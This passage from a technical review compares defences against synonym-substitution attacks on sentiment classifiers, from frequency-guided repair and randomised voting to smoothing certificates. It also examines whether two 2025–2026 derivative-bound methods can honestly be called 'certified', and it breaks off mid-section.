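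Metric learning, which trains a representation so that distances in it reflect similarity, is a less drastic approach. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang et al., 2022) applies it to word vectors, pulling each word towards its synonyms and pushing it away from other words while the classifier learns its task. A later method for shrinking interval boxes moves word vectors in much the same way. Synonyms become close but not identical, so the classifier can keep a small difference between "poor" and "weak" without a hard boundary between groups. However, a swap still changes the input, so the vectors alone don't guarantee that the label stays the same.

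### Defenders who know the attacker's synonyms

All of these defences except training with balls need a list of synonyms before training starts, and in most experiments the attacker uses the same list or a very similar one. ASCC trains on the substitution sets of the genetic attack. Dong and colleagues also used those sets for PWWS, which originally takes synonyms from WordNet. In the SEM experiments, the encoder and all the attacks drew their synonyms from the counter-fitted GloVe space. ATFL uses counter-fitted neighbours too. DNE starts from the genetic attack's lists and adds the neighbours of neighbours, but it is unclear from its description whether PWWS kept its WordNet synonyms.

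An attacker who uses another thesaurus, such as HowNet, can choose words outside the hull or the group. SEM does not protect against a swap between two groups. A network trained on hulls may be more robust, because its score probably varies little just outside them too, but its training does not ensure this. In the experiment without neighbours of neighbours, accuracy under attack fell by 45 points, which suggests that gaps in coverage can greatly weaken a defence. This evidence is indirect, because DNE also draws mixtures from those gaps when it classifies a review.

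Alshemali and Kalita (2020), in *Generalization to Mitigate Synonym Substitution Attacks*, tested one defence against attackers with different thesauruses. Their method finds the five most important words in an incoming review. For each of the five in turn, it replaces the word's vector with the average vector of its WordNet synonyms and classifies the review. The label is the majority vote of the five predictions. They tested it on 1,280 IMDb reviews with a GloVe BiLSTM:

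| Reviews | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.4% | 78.9% |
| Genetic attack (neighbours in vector space) | 23.5% | 72.7% |
| PWWS (WordNet) | 5.1% | 67.2% |

The defence raised accuracy by 62.1 points against PWWS and 49.2 against the genetic attack. Alshemali and Kalita suggest that the gain was larger for PWWS because both it and their defence use WordNet. But PWWS had also lowered accuracy more, so there was more to regain. Measured against the defended network's clean accuracy, the method recovered about 84% of the loss from PWWS and 89% of the loss from the genetic attack. By that measure, sharing WordNet with the attack gave no advantage. The undefended BiLSTM's clean accuracy was also about 15 points below that of most GloVe BiLSTMs, so the result may not carry over to better networks.

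A defender could train on several thesauruses at once, but each one adds more pairs that are not really synonyms, and the network would have to ignore the differences between the words in those pairs. The defender would still have to guess which thesauruses an attacker might use, and an attacker could instead take candidate words from a language model.

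## Detecting, repairing and voting when a review is classified

A defender can also check or change each incoming review, which requires little or no retraining of the classifier. Some defences look for signs of tampering, some try to restore the original words, and others classify many randomly changed copies of the review and take a vote. In most published tests, however, the attacker altered the reviews to fool the undefended classifier.

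### Rare words as a sign of tampering

Synonyms of common words are usually rarer than the words they replace. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured the difference for attacks on a GloVe LSTM on IMDb in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. The words that the genetic attack removed had an average log frequency of 6.2 in the training reviews (about 490 occurrences), and their replacements averaged 3.1 (about 22). For PWWS, the averages were 6.4 and 3.5. Replacing random words with random WordNet synonyms produced an even larger gap, 7.6 against 3.5, so much of the effect probably comes from the thesaurus and not from the attacker's search for harmful words.

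Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), reverses this tendency:

1. It selects every word in the review $X$ whose log frequency is below a threshold $\delta$.
2. For each of these words, it collects the WordNet synonyms and the six nearest GloVe neighbours, and inserts the most frequent of them if it is more common than the original. Call the result $X'$.
3. If $y$ is the label that the classifier gives to $X$, it flags the review as altered when $P(y \mid X) - P(y \mid X') > \gamma$.

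In one example, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a sentence praising a romantic comedy, and RoBERTa labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. After FGWS restored both words, RoBERTa labelled the sentence positive with 99.9% confidence.

Mozes and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that the method flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation reviews. The table shows their results for the GloVe LSTM, which classified 83.1% of unaltered reviews correctly. They attacked 2,000 test reviews and counted any that the LSTM had misclassified before the attack as errors. The third column shows results for a simpler repair, which replaces only the words missing from the training vocabulary and chooses related words at random. $F_1$ combines the share of altered reviews that the method detects with the share of its flags that are correct.

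| Attack | No repair | Unknown words replaced | FGWS | FGWS detection, $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 64.7% | 75.7% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Most harmful synonym for random words | 3.2% | 32.0% | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| Genetic | 1.2% | 10.9% | 54.9% | 78.0% |
| PWWS | 1.6% | 17.3% | 57.1% | 77.4% |

The evaluation used equal numbers of altered and unaltered reviews. If the detector catches a share $t$ of the altered ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

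$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1+t+f}.$$

With $f$ at about 10%, an $F_1$ of 77.4% means that FGWS caught roughly 69% of the reviews altered by PWWS.

Against the PWWS attack, FGWS raised the LSTM's accuracy by 55.5 points, but the LSTM was still less accurate than a convolutional network (70.2%) and RoBERTa (75.4%) with the same repair. When Mozes and colleagues applied FGWS's word changes to all the unaltered reviews, the LSTM's accuracy rose by one point.

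### Learned repair and outlier scores

Frequency is a crude signal because it ignores context. In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained two BERT-based networks that use the surrounding words to detect and repair changes. One predicts whether each word has been changed. The other takes the two words on either side of a suspicious word and estimates the original word's vector. The system, called DISP, then replaces the suspicious word with the vocabulary word whose vector is closest to the estimate.

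DISP is much better at finding misspellings than synonyms. On IMDb, it found 50% of the words in which an attacker had swapped two letters, and 89% of the words it flagged had been altered. When the attacker instead replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbors in a vector space, both figures were about 20%. In these tests, DISP protected a BERT classifier, not an LSTM.

A repair can help even if it misses many altered words, because undoing a few may be enough to restore the correct label. In the comparison by Mozes and colleagues, DISP raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 41.0% to 68.7%, and FGWS raised it to 75.4%.

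Outlier detection treats the text as a single point and asks whether it lies unusually far from its neighbours. Omar and Sukthankar, in *Text-Defend*, a 2023 conference paper, used the local outlier factor. If $r(x)$ is the average distance from text $x$ to its 20 nearest neighbours, after a correction that evens out very small distances, the factor is

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{y \in N(x)} \frac{r(x)}{r(y)}.$$

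A text that is 6 units from its neighbours scores 3 if those neighbours are typically 2 units from their own. An ordinary text scores about 1.

Omar and Sukthankar used an LSTM with GloVe vectors, but they tested it on Yelp reviews, single-sentence film reviews and news, not on IMDb. They also intended their outlier method mainly for cleaning training data. On single-sentence film reviews altered by the genetic attack, it had an $F_1$ of 57.2%, compared with 55.6% for FGWS and 45.5% for DISP.

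These small differences are weak evidence. For another attack on the LSTM, the outlier method's three scores are identical on film sentences and on news, which suggests a copying error. The published threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly every ordinary text, so it may refer to a different setting of the software.

### Random copies and a vote

Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so further random changes may push an altered review back across the decision boundary. Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested this in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, using short news texts that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network. Hiding 40% of the words at random restored the correct label for half of the altered texts, while accuracy on unaltered texts stayed above 90%.

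The RS&V defence makes 25 copies of a review. On IMDb it replaces 80% of the words in each copy with random synonyms, leaving the most common words alone. It adds up the classifier's scores over all the copies and returns the label with the highest total. If this label differs from the one the classifier gives the review as received, RS&V also flags the review as altered.

A small example shows what voting can do. Suppose each copy of an altered review independently has a 70% chance of receiving the correct label. A simple majority of five copies is then correct with probability

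$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

With 25 copies, the probability rises to 98%. But if each copy has only a 40% chance, five copies give the correct label 32% of the time and 25 copies only 15%. Voting strengthens whichever label is already more common among the copies, so it can't recover the correct label when the attacker has pushed a review far past the decision boundary.

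Adding scores can also give a different result from counting votes. If three copies have log-odds of 0.2, 0.3 and −2.0 for the correct label, that label wins the vote two to one but loses when the scores are added, because their sum is −1.5.

On IMDb, Wang and colleagues tested a convolutional network, BERT and RoBERTa, but no LSTM. PWWS reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 87.2% to 1.5%. RS&V raised it to 80.2%, compared with 64.7% for FGWS and 43.1% for DISP. With RS&V, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 86.3%.

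Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, classify a review by majority vote over altered copies of its sentences. They copy each sentence several times, and in each copy they correct the spelling of random words, replace them with synonyms or delete them. Attacks had reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 80% to between 0% and 44%, and the defence restored it to a level not significantly different from 80%. However, with about 100 reviews per attack, the margin of error is about eight points in either direction.

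The paper also argues mathematically that the defence overcomes small attacks, but the argument doesn't guarantee this. Its "probability" that the defence changes the right words is the number of sentences times the number of copies of each times the number of ways to choose the words to change. For ten sentences of 20 words, with one copy of each and five changes per copy, the formula gives 155,040, although a probability can't exceed 1.

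### From a vote to a guarantee

The defender can get a valid guarantee by choosing the random changes carefully. The general method is called randomised smoothing, and *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu) applies it to synonyms. Randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so unlike interval bounds, it doesn't have to track values through an LSTM's gates.

Give each word $w$ a pool of words from which the random copies draw with equal probability, and let all the pools be the same size. Let $p$ be the probability that a random copy of the original review gets the correct label. If an attacker replaces $w$ with $w'$, the copies draw from the pool of $w'$ instead. Suppose the two pools share a fraction $o$ of their words. The two draws can then be arranged to give the same word with probability $o$. For $R$ replaced words, all the draws agree with probability $o_1 o_2 \cdots o_R$. The attack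 can therefore lower the probability of the correct label by at most

$$q = 1 - o_1 o_2 \cdots o_R .$$

With two labels, the vote over all possible copies is certain to stay correct if

$$p - q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

To cover every permitted attack, the defender finds the smallest overlap for each word, then uses the $R$ words for which it is lowest. If these overlaps are all 0.9, four replacements give $q = 0.34$, so $p$ must be above 0.84. Six replacements require $p$ above 0.97. Seven give $q = 0.52$, so no classifier can meet the condition.

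RanMASK, a method from 2021, hides random words instead of replacing them. If a copy of an $L$-word review shows only $k$ words and the attacker has changed $d$ words, none of the changed words is visible with probability

$$\binom{L-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k}.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives $q$, which doesn't depend on which words the attacker inserted, so the guarantee needs no list of synonyms. RanMASK tightens the bound slightly by counting only the copies that were classified correctly before the attack, since the attacker can't make the others worse.

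This is demanding for long reviews. TextFooler changes about 11 words in a 200-word review. To cover that many changes, the basic bound requires each copy to show no more than 11 words and $p$ to be above 0.97. The classifier would have to recognise the sentiment almost every time from about one word in 18.

*Text-CRS* (2024) extends smoothing to attacks that reorder, insert or delete words as well as replace them. It treats each edit as a rearrangement of positions plus a change in the word vectors, and derives its bounds by adding random noise to both.

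All these guarantees are statistical because the defender estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies. If all $n$ copies get the correct label, $p$ is at least $0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. For 25 copies this lower limit is 0.89, which is enough for the example with four replacements but not for the one with six. The masking example would need 106 copies, all labelled correctly.

### Two defences from 2025

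*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (El Lel et al., 2025) drops the requirement that random replacements be synonyms. Its first method replaces about a third of the words, apart from very common ones, with random words from the dataset's vocabulary, and averages the predictions for nine such copies. El Lel and colleagues first targeted the words with the most influence on the label, but choosing words uniformly at random worked better.

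El Lel and colleagues tested an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on IMDb and Yelp, and do not mention GloVe. For the LSTM on IMDb, random replacement raised accuracy on reviews altered by TextFooler to 86%, above the original accuracy of 83.4%. They suggest that the random words also corrected some of the classifier's own mistakes. But they may have altered only reviews that the LSTM had first classified correctly, in which case a perfect repair would score 100%, and 86% would mean that some damage remained.

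Their second method trains another classifier to combine the outputs of random replacement, FGWS and RS&V. Averaged over all networks, datasets and attacks, the best version labelled 93.17% of altered reviews correctly, compared with 83.7% for random replacement alone, 75.7% for RS&V and 70.3% for FGWS. This classifier was trained on reviews altered by the same three attacks used in the test, so the gain may be smaller against a new attack.

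Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, try to reverse specific word substitutions. They attack a classifier many times in advance and record which substitutions tend to change its label. When an incoming review contains a replacement word from this list, the defence restores the original word. If several reversals are possible, it makes several versions of the review and takes a majority vote that includes the review as received. If the vote is tied, the defence chooses the opposite of the label the classifier first gave.

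The main tests used BERT, but Enhos and colleagues also defended a recurrent network on IMDb, which they call WordRNN. They don't say whether it used GloVe vectors. The results depended heavily on which network had supplied the list of substitutions:

| Network attacked to build the list | WordRNN, clean accuracy | PWWS, $F_1$ | TextFooler, $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordRNN | 90.96% | 88.28% | 97.51% |
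| Convolutional network | 77.16% | 83.79% | 85.49% |
| BERT | 65.01% | 73.94% | 78.57% |

A list from the wrong network makes the defence change words in ordinary reviews and causes many new errors. An adapted version of TextFooler produced the list, which partly explains the defence's high score against TextFooler. The defence rarely finds all the altered words. On BERT, it reversed 22.1% of the substitutions, compared with 68.9% for FGWS, but 78.7% of its reversals restored the exact original word, compared with 42.0% for FGWS.

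### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows that a site uses FGWS can avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues found that attacks limited to replacements of equal frequency were much less effective, because fewer candidates remained. They call these experiments preliminary and give no figures. An attacker could also run an ordinary search on the classifier and FGWS together to find words that get past both.

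Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on a convolutional network with AG's News. The table shows accuracy when the attacker ignores the defence and when the attack queries the defended system:

| Attack | FGWS, ignored | FGWS, attacked through | RS&V, ignored | RS&V, attacked through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
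| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Label only | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit once attacks could query it. Under the genetic attack, for example, it added less than five points to the undefended network's 43.6% accuracy. FGWS follows a fixed rule, so an attacker can use a search to discover the rule's effects from the outputs.

RS&V appears to withstand these attacks, but they weren't designed for random outputs. If the vote is close, the share of correct votes among 25 copies has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/25} = 0.1$, or ten percentage points, across repeated queries. Swapping one synonym may shift the share by much less, so an ordinary search often keeps a swap that only looked useful by chance. An attacker could repeat each query 100 times and average the results, which would reduce the noise to one percentage point.

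The label-only row confirms that the attacks were too weak. An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore it and use the old attack, so knowing about the defence should never raise the classifier's accuracy, but here accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.4%.

Results on IMDb from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues raise more doubt. When they averaged a GloVe LSTM's predictions over random synonyms, the genetic attack without its language-model filter still cut accuracy to 8.1%. Their defence wasn't identical to RS&V, however, and an attacker has more words to change in a long review than in a news text.

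The other tests leave the question open. The middle column lists only the networks on which each defence's own developers tested it:

| Defence | Networks in the developers' own IMDb tests | Attack through the defence, by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | GloVe LSTM, convolutional, RoBERTa | only on news, with a convolutional network |
| DISP | BERT | no |
| Outlier factor | none; GloVe LSTM on other datasets | no |
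| RS&V | convolutional, BERT, RoBERTa | only on news, with a convolutional network |
| Voting over sentences | BERT | no |
| Random vocabulary words and the combined classifier | LSTM (GloVe not mentioned), convolutional, BERT | no |
| Reversing listed substitutions | recurrent (word vectors not specified), convolutional, BERT | no |

El Lel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows their defences could adapt to them. Omar and Sukthankar make a similar point about their own defence, which an attacker could try to evade by submitting clusters of altered texts so that none of them looks isolated. The obvious way around a list of known substitutions is to use words that aren't on it.

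Attackers can adapt in some ways without access to the defended system. An attacker with a copy of the undefended classifier could keep searching until the wrong label has 95% confidence, instead of stopping as soon as the label changes. More of the random copies of the review would then probably keep the wrong label. This would require changing more words, which might make the review less natural, but long reviews contain many words to choose from.

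A smoothing certificate avoids this problem because its proof covers every attack that stays within the permitted changes, including attacks by someone who knows the whole defence.

### False alarms and extra model calls

A detector that scores well on a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms when few incoming reviews are altered. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reviews are adversarial, and a detector catches 70% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then flags 7 altered reviews and 99 ordinary ones, so about 93% of its alarms are false. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. In the RoBERTa tests on IMDb, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of altered reviews, depending on the attack and on whether the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% or 5% of unaltered reviews.

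The combined classifier of El Lel and colleagues probably raises even more false alarms. Its logistic regression version had an average precision of 81.74%, so about 18% of the reviews it flagged were unaltered. If half of the test reviews were unaltered and it caught about 92% of the altered ones, it wrongly flagged around 20% of the unaltered reviews.

A false alarm does the most harm if the site rejects the review or sends it to a moderator. If the defence only substitutes its own label, a false alarm does no harm when the review was already misclassified. When RS&V is used this way, its small drop in clean accuracy is a better measure of harm than the number of reviews it flags.

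These defenses also require extra computation. FGWS runs the classifier twice, on the review before and after its word changes. RS&V needs 26 runs, one for the original and 25 for the copies, and random vocabulary replacement needs nine. Combining all three takes about 36 runs if they share the original review and RS&V keeps its 25 copies. This may be practical for an LSTM because it is small, but DISP has to run BERT on every review, which could take far more computation than the classification itself.

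Enhos and colleagues estimate that their defence adds about one run of the classifier, although voting requires running it on every version of the review. They build the list of substitutions in less than an hour on one graphics processor, but the WordRNN results suggest that a defender would have to rebuild it for each new classifier.

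## Limiting how strongly the output can change: derivative bounds

Two methods from Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco train the network so that changes in its input have only a weak effect on its output, whereas detectors, repairs and votes leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Bouri and Saoud introduced growth bound matrices (GBM) in 2025, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) added a limit on second derivatives. In the published IMDb results, these methods protect a GloVe BiLSTM with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics, the second method lowered the BiLSTM's clean accuracy from 74.7% to 66.4%. Both papers call their results certified, but neither proves anything about a whole review. The second method's apparent gain over the first may come from counting different reviews.

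### A limit for each input and output

Let $F$ be a function with several inputs and outputs. A growth bound matrix $M$ for $F$ limits each of its partial derivatives over the whole range of permitted inputs:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for every permitted } x .$$

By the mean value theorem, moving the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes $F_i$ by its gradient at some point in between, multiplied by $\delta$. Since $M$ limits the gradient at every such point,

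$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

If one output has the limits $M = (0.5, 0.2)$ and the two inputs shift by $\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$, the output can move by at most $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.23$. When the output is the score for the correct label, this shift can't change the label if the score starts at 0.30, but the bound doesn't rule out a change if it starts at 0.20.

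The sum ignores signs, so it can greatly overstate the effect of a swap. In the earlier example of two synonyms with the vectors $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, 0.7)$, the output was the second coordinate minus the first. Both derivative limits are 1 and both coordinates move by 0.4, so the bound allows a shift of 0.8, although the output doesn't change.

Because $M$ depends only on the network's weights and the range of its inputs, the method needs no list of synonyms for training, unlike interval training, ATFL, SEM and ASCC. But the penalty applies equally whether a word is replaced by a synonym or an opposite, so a network trained this way might also fail to respond to small edits that reverse a review's sentiment. Neither paper tests for this, which could be done with the revised reviews of Kaushik and colleagues.

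### Bounding one LSTM cell

Bouri and Saoud apply the definition to one step of the LSTM. The step's inputs are the current word's vector, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state, and its output is the new hidden state $h_t$. With 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and 64 hidden units, there are $300 + 64 + 64 = 428$ inputs and 64 outputs, so $M$ has 27,392 entries for each reading direction.

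The simplest entries describe how a hidden unit responds to its own previous cell state:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = o_t\, f_t\, \bigl(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\bigr).$$

The method first finds a range for each factor. Suppose the output gate is at most 0.6, the forget gate is at most 0.8, and the new cell state lies between −0.54 and 0.82. The last factor reaches its maximum of 1 when the cell state is zero, which this range includes, so the limit is $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 0.48$. If the cell state instead lay between 0.5 and 0.82, the last factor would be at most 0.79, and the limit would be 0.38. The entries for the word vector are bounded in the same way, but they have more terms, each containing one of the network's weights.

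Training then minimises

$$(1-\beta)\cdot \text{loss} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij},$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and stability. The GloVe vectors stay fixed. In one comparison, the penalty reduced the sum of the entries for the BiLSTM from 96.50 to 45.33.

Bouri and Saoud compute $M$ only for the last cell in each direction, because the classifier uses the final hidden states. The penalty can still make the network less sensitive to earlier words, since an LSTM uses the same weights at every position. In this respect, it resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights. The penalty for their convolutional network is even more similar, because each entry of $M$ is the absolute value of the largest relevant filter weight. Neither paper compares GBM with a stronger ordinary weight penalty, so it isn't clear how much the derivative bounds contribute.

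GBM works on only one cell per direction, which makes training fast but leaves most of the review outside the bound. On IMDb, each pass through the training data took 25 seconds with GBM and 4 minutes 53 seconds with interval bounds, which must be computed at every position of reviews up to 512 words long.

### Adding second derivatives

S-GBT stands for smooth growth bound tensor. It is a three-dimensional table $T$ that limits how quickly the derivatives themselves can change:

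$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x)\right| \le T_{ijk} .$$

Bouri and colleagues add a second penalty to the training objective, which becomes

$$\text{loss} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j,k} T_{ijk} .$$

For an LSTM of the same size, $T$ has $64 \times 428 \times 428$ entries per direction, or about 11.7 million. Bouri and colleagues call the method lightweight but report no training time.

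They argue that a network with small derivatives can still fail if those derivatives change sharply. For instance, a particle swarm attack may find several swaps that do more damage together than separately, and second derivatives describe such interactions. The argument suits a calculation over the whole network better than theirs, which again covers only the last cell in each direction. That cell reads one word, and two words swapped earlier in the review affect it only through the previous states, so $T$ contains no entry for their interaction.

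The theorem in the paper bounds the output's movement by

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

The first sum is the GBM bound, which is sufficient by itself, so adding the nonnegative second sum can't tighten it. Suppose the example above also has $T_{11} = 0.4$, $T_{12} = T_{21} = 0.1$ and $T_{22} = 0.2$. The second sum is then 0.046, and the permitted shift grows from 0.23 to 0.276. The "tighter certified robustness" that the paper claims could therefore come only from training, if the extra penalty also made $M$ smaller.

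Second derivatives would help if the bound used the gradient at the review instead of the worst gradient anywhere. If the gradient at the review were $(0.10, 0.05)$, the first sum would be 0.05 and the whole bound 0.096, less than half of 0.23. The published proof derives this version as an intermediate step, but then replaces the gradient at the review with $M$, which removes the advantage.

The LSTM formulas for $T$ also leave out some terms. Differentiating $\partial h_t/\partial c_{t-1}$ with respect to a coordinate $x$ of the current word's vector gives

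$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x} f_t \tanh'(c_t) + o_t \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x}\tanh'(c_t) + o_t f_t \tanh''(c_t)\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x} .$$

The published expression omits the first term, and an accompanying formula wrongly sets the second to zero. When $c_t = 0$, the third term is also zero, so the expression gives zero whatever the gate values. If both gates equal 0.5 and both have a weight of 0.2 on $x$, the true value is 0.05. The tensor can therefore understate these derivatives. The error looks easy to correct and hardly matters for a training penalty, but a proof can't rely on a bound that the true derivative may exceed.

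### The shared comparison and where it came from

Both papers compare their methods with the same four earlier defences. The baseline rows are older than either paper. They appear in Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, along with the results for the undefended BiLSTM. All figures are percentages for a GloVe BiLSTM on IMDb:

| Defence | Source | Clean accuracy | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
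|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (IBP) | Yang and colleagues | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| ATFL | Yang and colleagues | 85.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| SEM | Yang and colleagues | 86.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| ASCC | Yang and colleagues | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 |
| FTML | Yang and colleagues | 87.2 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| GBM | Bouri and Saoud | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| S-GBT | Bouri and colleagues | 88.4 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 92.4 |

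The GBM paper and the 2022 paper share 80 baseline figures, identical to the last digit, across two kinds of network and two datasets. This can't be a coincidence, because an experiment with newly trained networks and a new random sample of reviews would not reproduce them. Neither of the later papers cites Yang and colleagues, and both omit FTML, the method the 2022 paper introduced.

FTML (fast triplet metric learning), the metric-learning defence described earlier, pulls synonyms together while the classifier trains. In the GBM inequality, it reduces $|\delta_j|$, the distance a swap covers, whereas GBM reduces $M_{ij}$, the network's response to that distance. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the word "substantial" had an average distance after training of 0.0004 from one group of its synonyms, 3.85 from a second group with another sense, and 6.69 from a group of unrelated words.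 Replacing it with a synonym from the first group therefore barely changes the input, but replacing it with one from the second still changes the input much more.

They also took the vectors from an FTML-trained LSTM, froze them and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 87.8% on clean reviews and between 80.7% and 81.0% under the three attacks. With frozen GloVe vectors, accuracy under attack was at most 4.0%, so most of the protection evidently came from the FTML-trained vectors.

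If the rows are comparable, FTML beats GBM by 2.2 points under PWWS and 1.4 under the genetic attack, and loses only under the particle swarm attack. But FTML trained on the same synonym lists that the attacks used, an advantage GBM didn't have. GBM's lead over ASCC, the best baseline in its own paper, is also small under PWWS (2.6 points) and the genetic attack (1.0). With 1,000 reviews per test, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.9 points.

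The particle swarm column is even harder to interpret. For the five defences that Yang and colleagues tested, the swarm and PWWS results differ by at most 1.8 points, probably because both attacks drew on the same lists of up to eight counter-fitted neighbours. The difference is 7.5 points for GBM and 6.3 for S-GBT. Both later papers take the swarm's substitutes from HowNet and those of PWWS from WordNet. HowNet offers more words, which should make the swarm stronger, not weaker. The swarm may have had less time to search in the later experiments, or these networks may resist it better.

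S4 is a network that, like an LSTM, reads a text step by step, but it updates its memory with linear equations. With GBM, it kept 49.4% accuracy under PWWS and 42.6% under the particle swarm, so the swarm was the stronger attack on this architecture. The derivatives in a linear cell are constant and $M$ gives them exactly, so the S4 result also shows that accurate derivative limits do not guarantee robustness.

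GBM's clean accuracy is more convincing evidence in its favour, because it is measured on the full test set and is unaffected by differences between attacks. GBM reaches 89.6%, slightly above the undefended BiLSTM's 89.1%, whereas every earlier defence in the table lost between two and twelve points.

The training times do not come from the 2022 paper. Yang and colleagues measured 48 minutes per pass for interval training on the LSTM, 22 for ATFL, six for ASCC, and one each for FTML, SEM and ordinary training. Their time for interval training is ten times what Bouri and Saoud measured. Hardware and code must differ a great deal between the two papers, so only times from the same paper are worth comparing.

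### What "certified" refers to

Bouri and Saoud state that GBM achieves 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDb, about 16.7 points more than interval training. Both results come from the particle swarm column, where interval training has 67.6%. These percentages are the shares of reviews still classified correctly after one attack search, so they are upper limits on robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit.

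A certified accuracy of 84.3% is implausible, because the same table shows that PWWS reduced the network's accuracy to 76.8%. If a proof covers the substitutions that PWWS used, it can't certify any review whose predicted label PWWS changed. Certified accuracy could exceed 76.8% only if the proof excluded some of those substitutions or applied to an easier sample of reviews.

Bouri and colleagues use the word in the same way. They claim 90.7% certified robust accuracy on Yahoo! Answers for a convolutional network, but this figure also comes from a particle swarm attack. The network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so no proof can show that it classifies 90.7% of all texts correctly under attack.

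Neither paper reports a certificate for any review, even in its appendices. The mathematical statements concern a single LSTM cell, and the last cells of a BiLSTM don't fully account for a change to even one word. The forward LSTM reads the review's last word in its final cell, but the backward LSTM reads it first, so the word's effect passes through every later backward step, and the calculation bounds none of those steps.

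### What a proof for a whole review would need

A proof would have to follow a possible change from the first word to the last. Let $d_t$ list the largest shift that the substitution set at position $t$ allows in each coordinate of the word vector. Let $e_t$ list the largest resulting changes in the hidden and cell states after position $t$, with $e_0 = 0$. If the matrix $A$ limits how strongly the new states respond to the old ones and $B$ limits how strongly they respond to the word, then

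$$e_t \le A\,e_{t-1} + B\,d_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_L \le \sum_{t=1}^{L} A^{L-t} B\,d_t .$$

GBM supplies only part of $A$ and $B$, because it bounds the derivatives of the hidden state but not of the cell state, which the LSTM also passes on. The proof would need the missing entries and a separate calculation for the backward LSTM. It would then multiply the final changes by the absolute weights of the output layer, add the products, and certify the review if its score exceeded the total.

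The usefulness of the bound depends on whether changes shrink or grow from one step to the next. In a simplified case with a single state, suppose the attacker may replace all 200 words of a review and each swap adds at most 0.01 to the change. If each step passes on at most 0.9 of the change so far, the total stays below 0.1. If the factor is 1.05, the limit is about 3,460, which is useless because a hidden state can't move by more than 2. An LSTM that retains information well has forget gates near 1, and the hidden state's influence on the gates adds to the factor. The derivative penalty lowers these factors, but neither paper reports them.

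In principle, a network could also lower the GBM penalty without making its final score any less sensitive. It could halve its hidden states, which halves their derivatives, and double the weights of the layer that follows. Training applies a light penalty to all weights, which discourages this, and the results under attack suggest that the network didn't lower the GBM penalty in this way alone. Still, a small sum of entries in $M$ is weak evidence about how easily the label can change unless the calculation includes the output layer.

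Existing tools could test these networks. One could apply the interval bounds of Jia and colleagues to the trained BiLSTM, or check every variant with one or two replacements, as Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni did for other defences. The interval method might well certify nothing, as happened with their hull-trained network, so the exhaustive check would be more informative.

### The gain from S-GBT depends on which reviews count

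The S-GBT paper measures accuracy under attack on 1,000 reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the BiLSTM's accuracy under the particle swarm attack (92.4%) can exceed its clean accuracy (88.4%). Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate of its accuracy under attack over all reviews.

Bouri and Saoud say that they attacked 1,000 randomly sampled test reviews. They don't say whether they counted those that the network had misclassified from the start, though their wording suggests it. The table therefore converts the GBM results in both ways:

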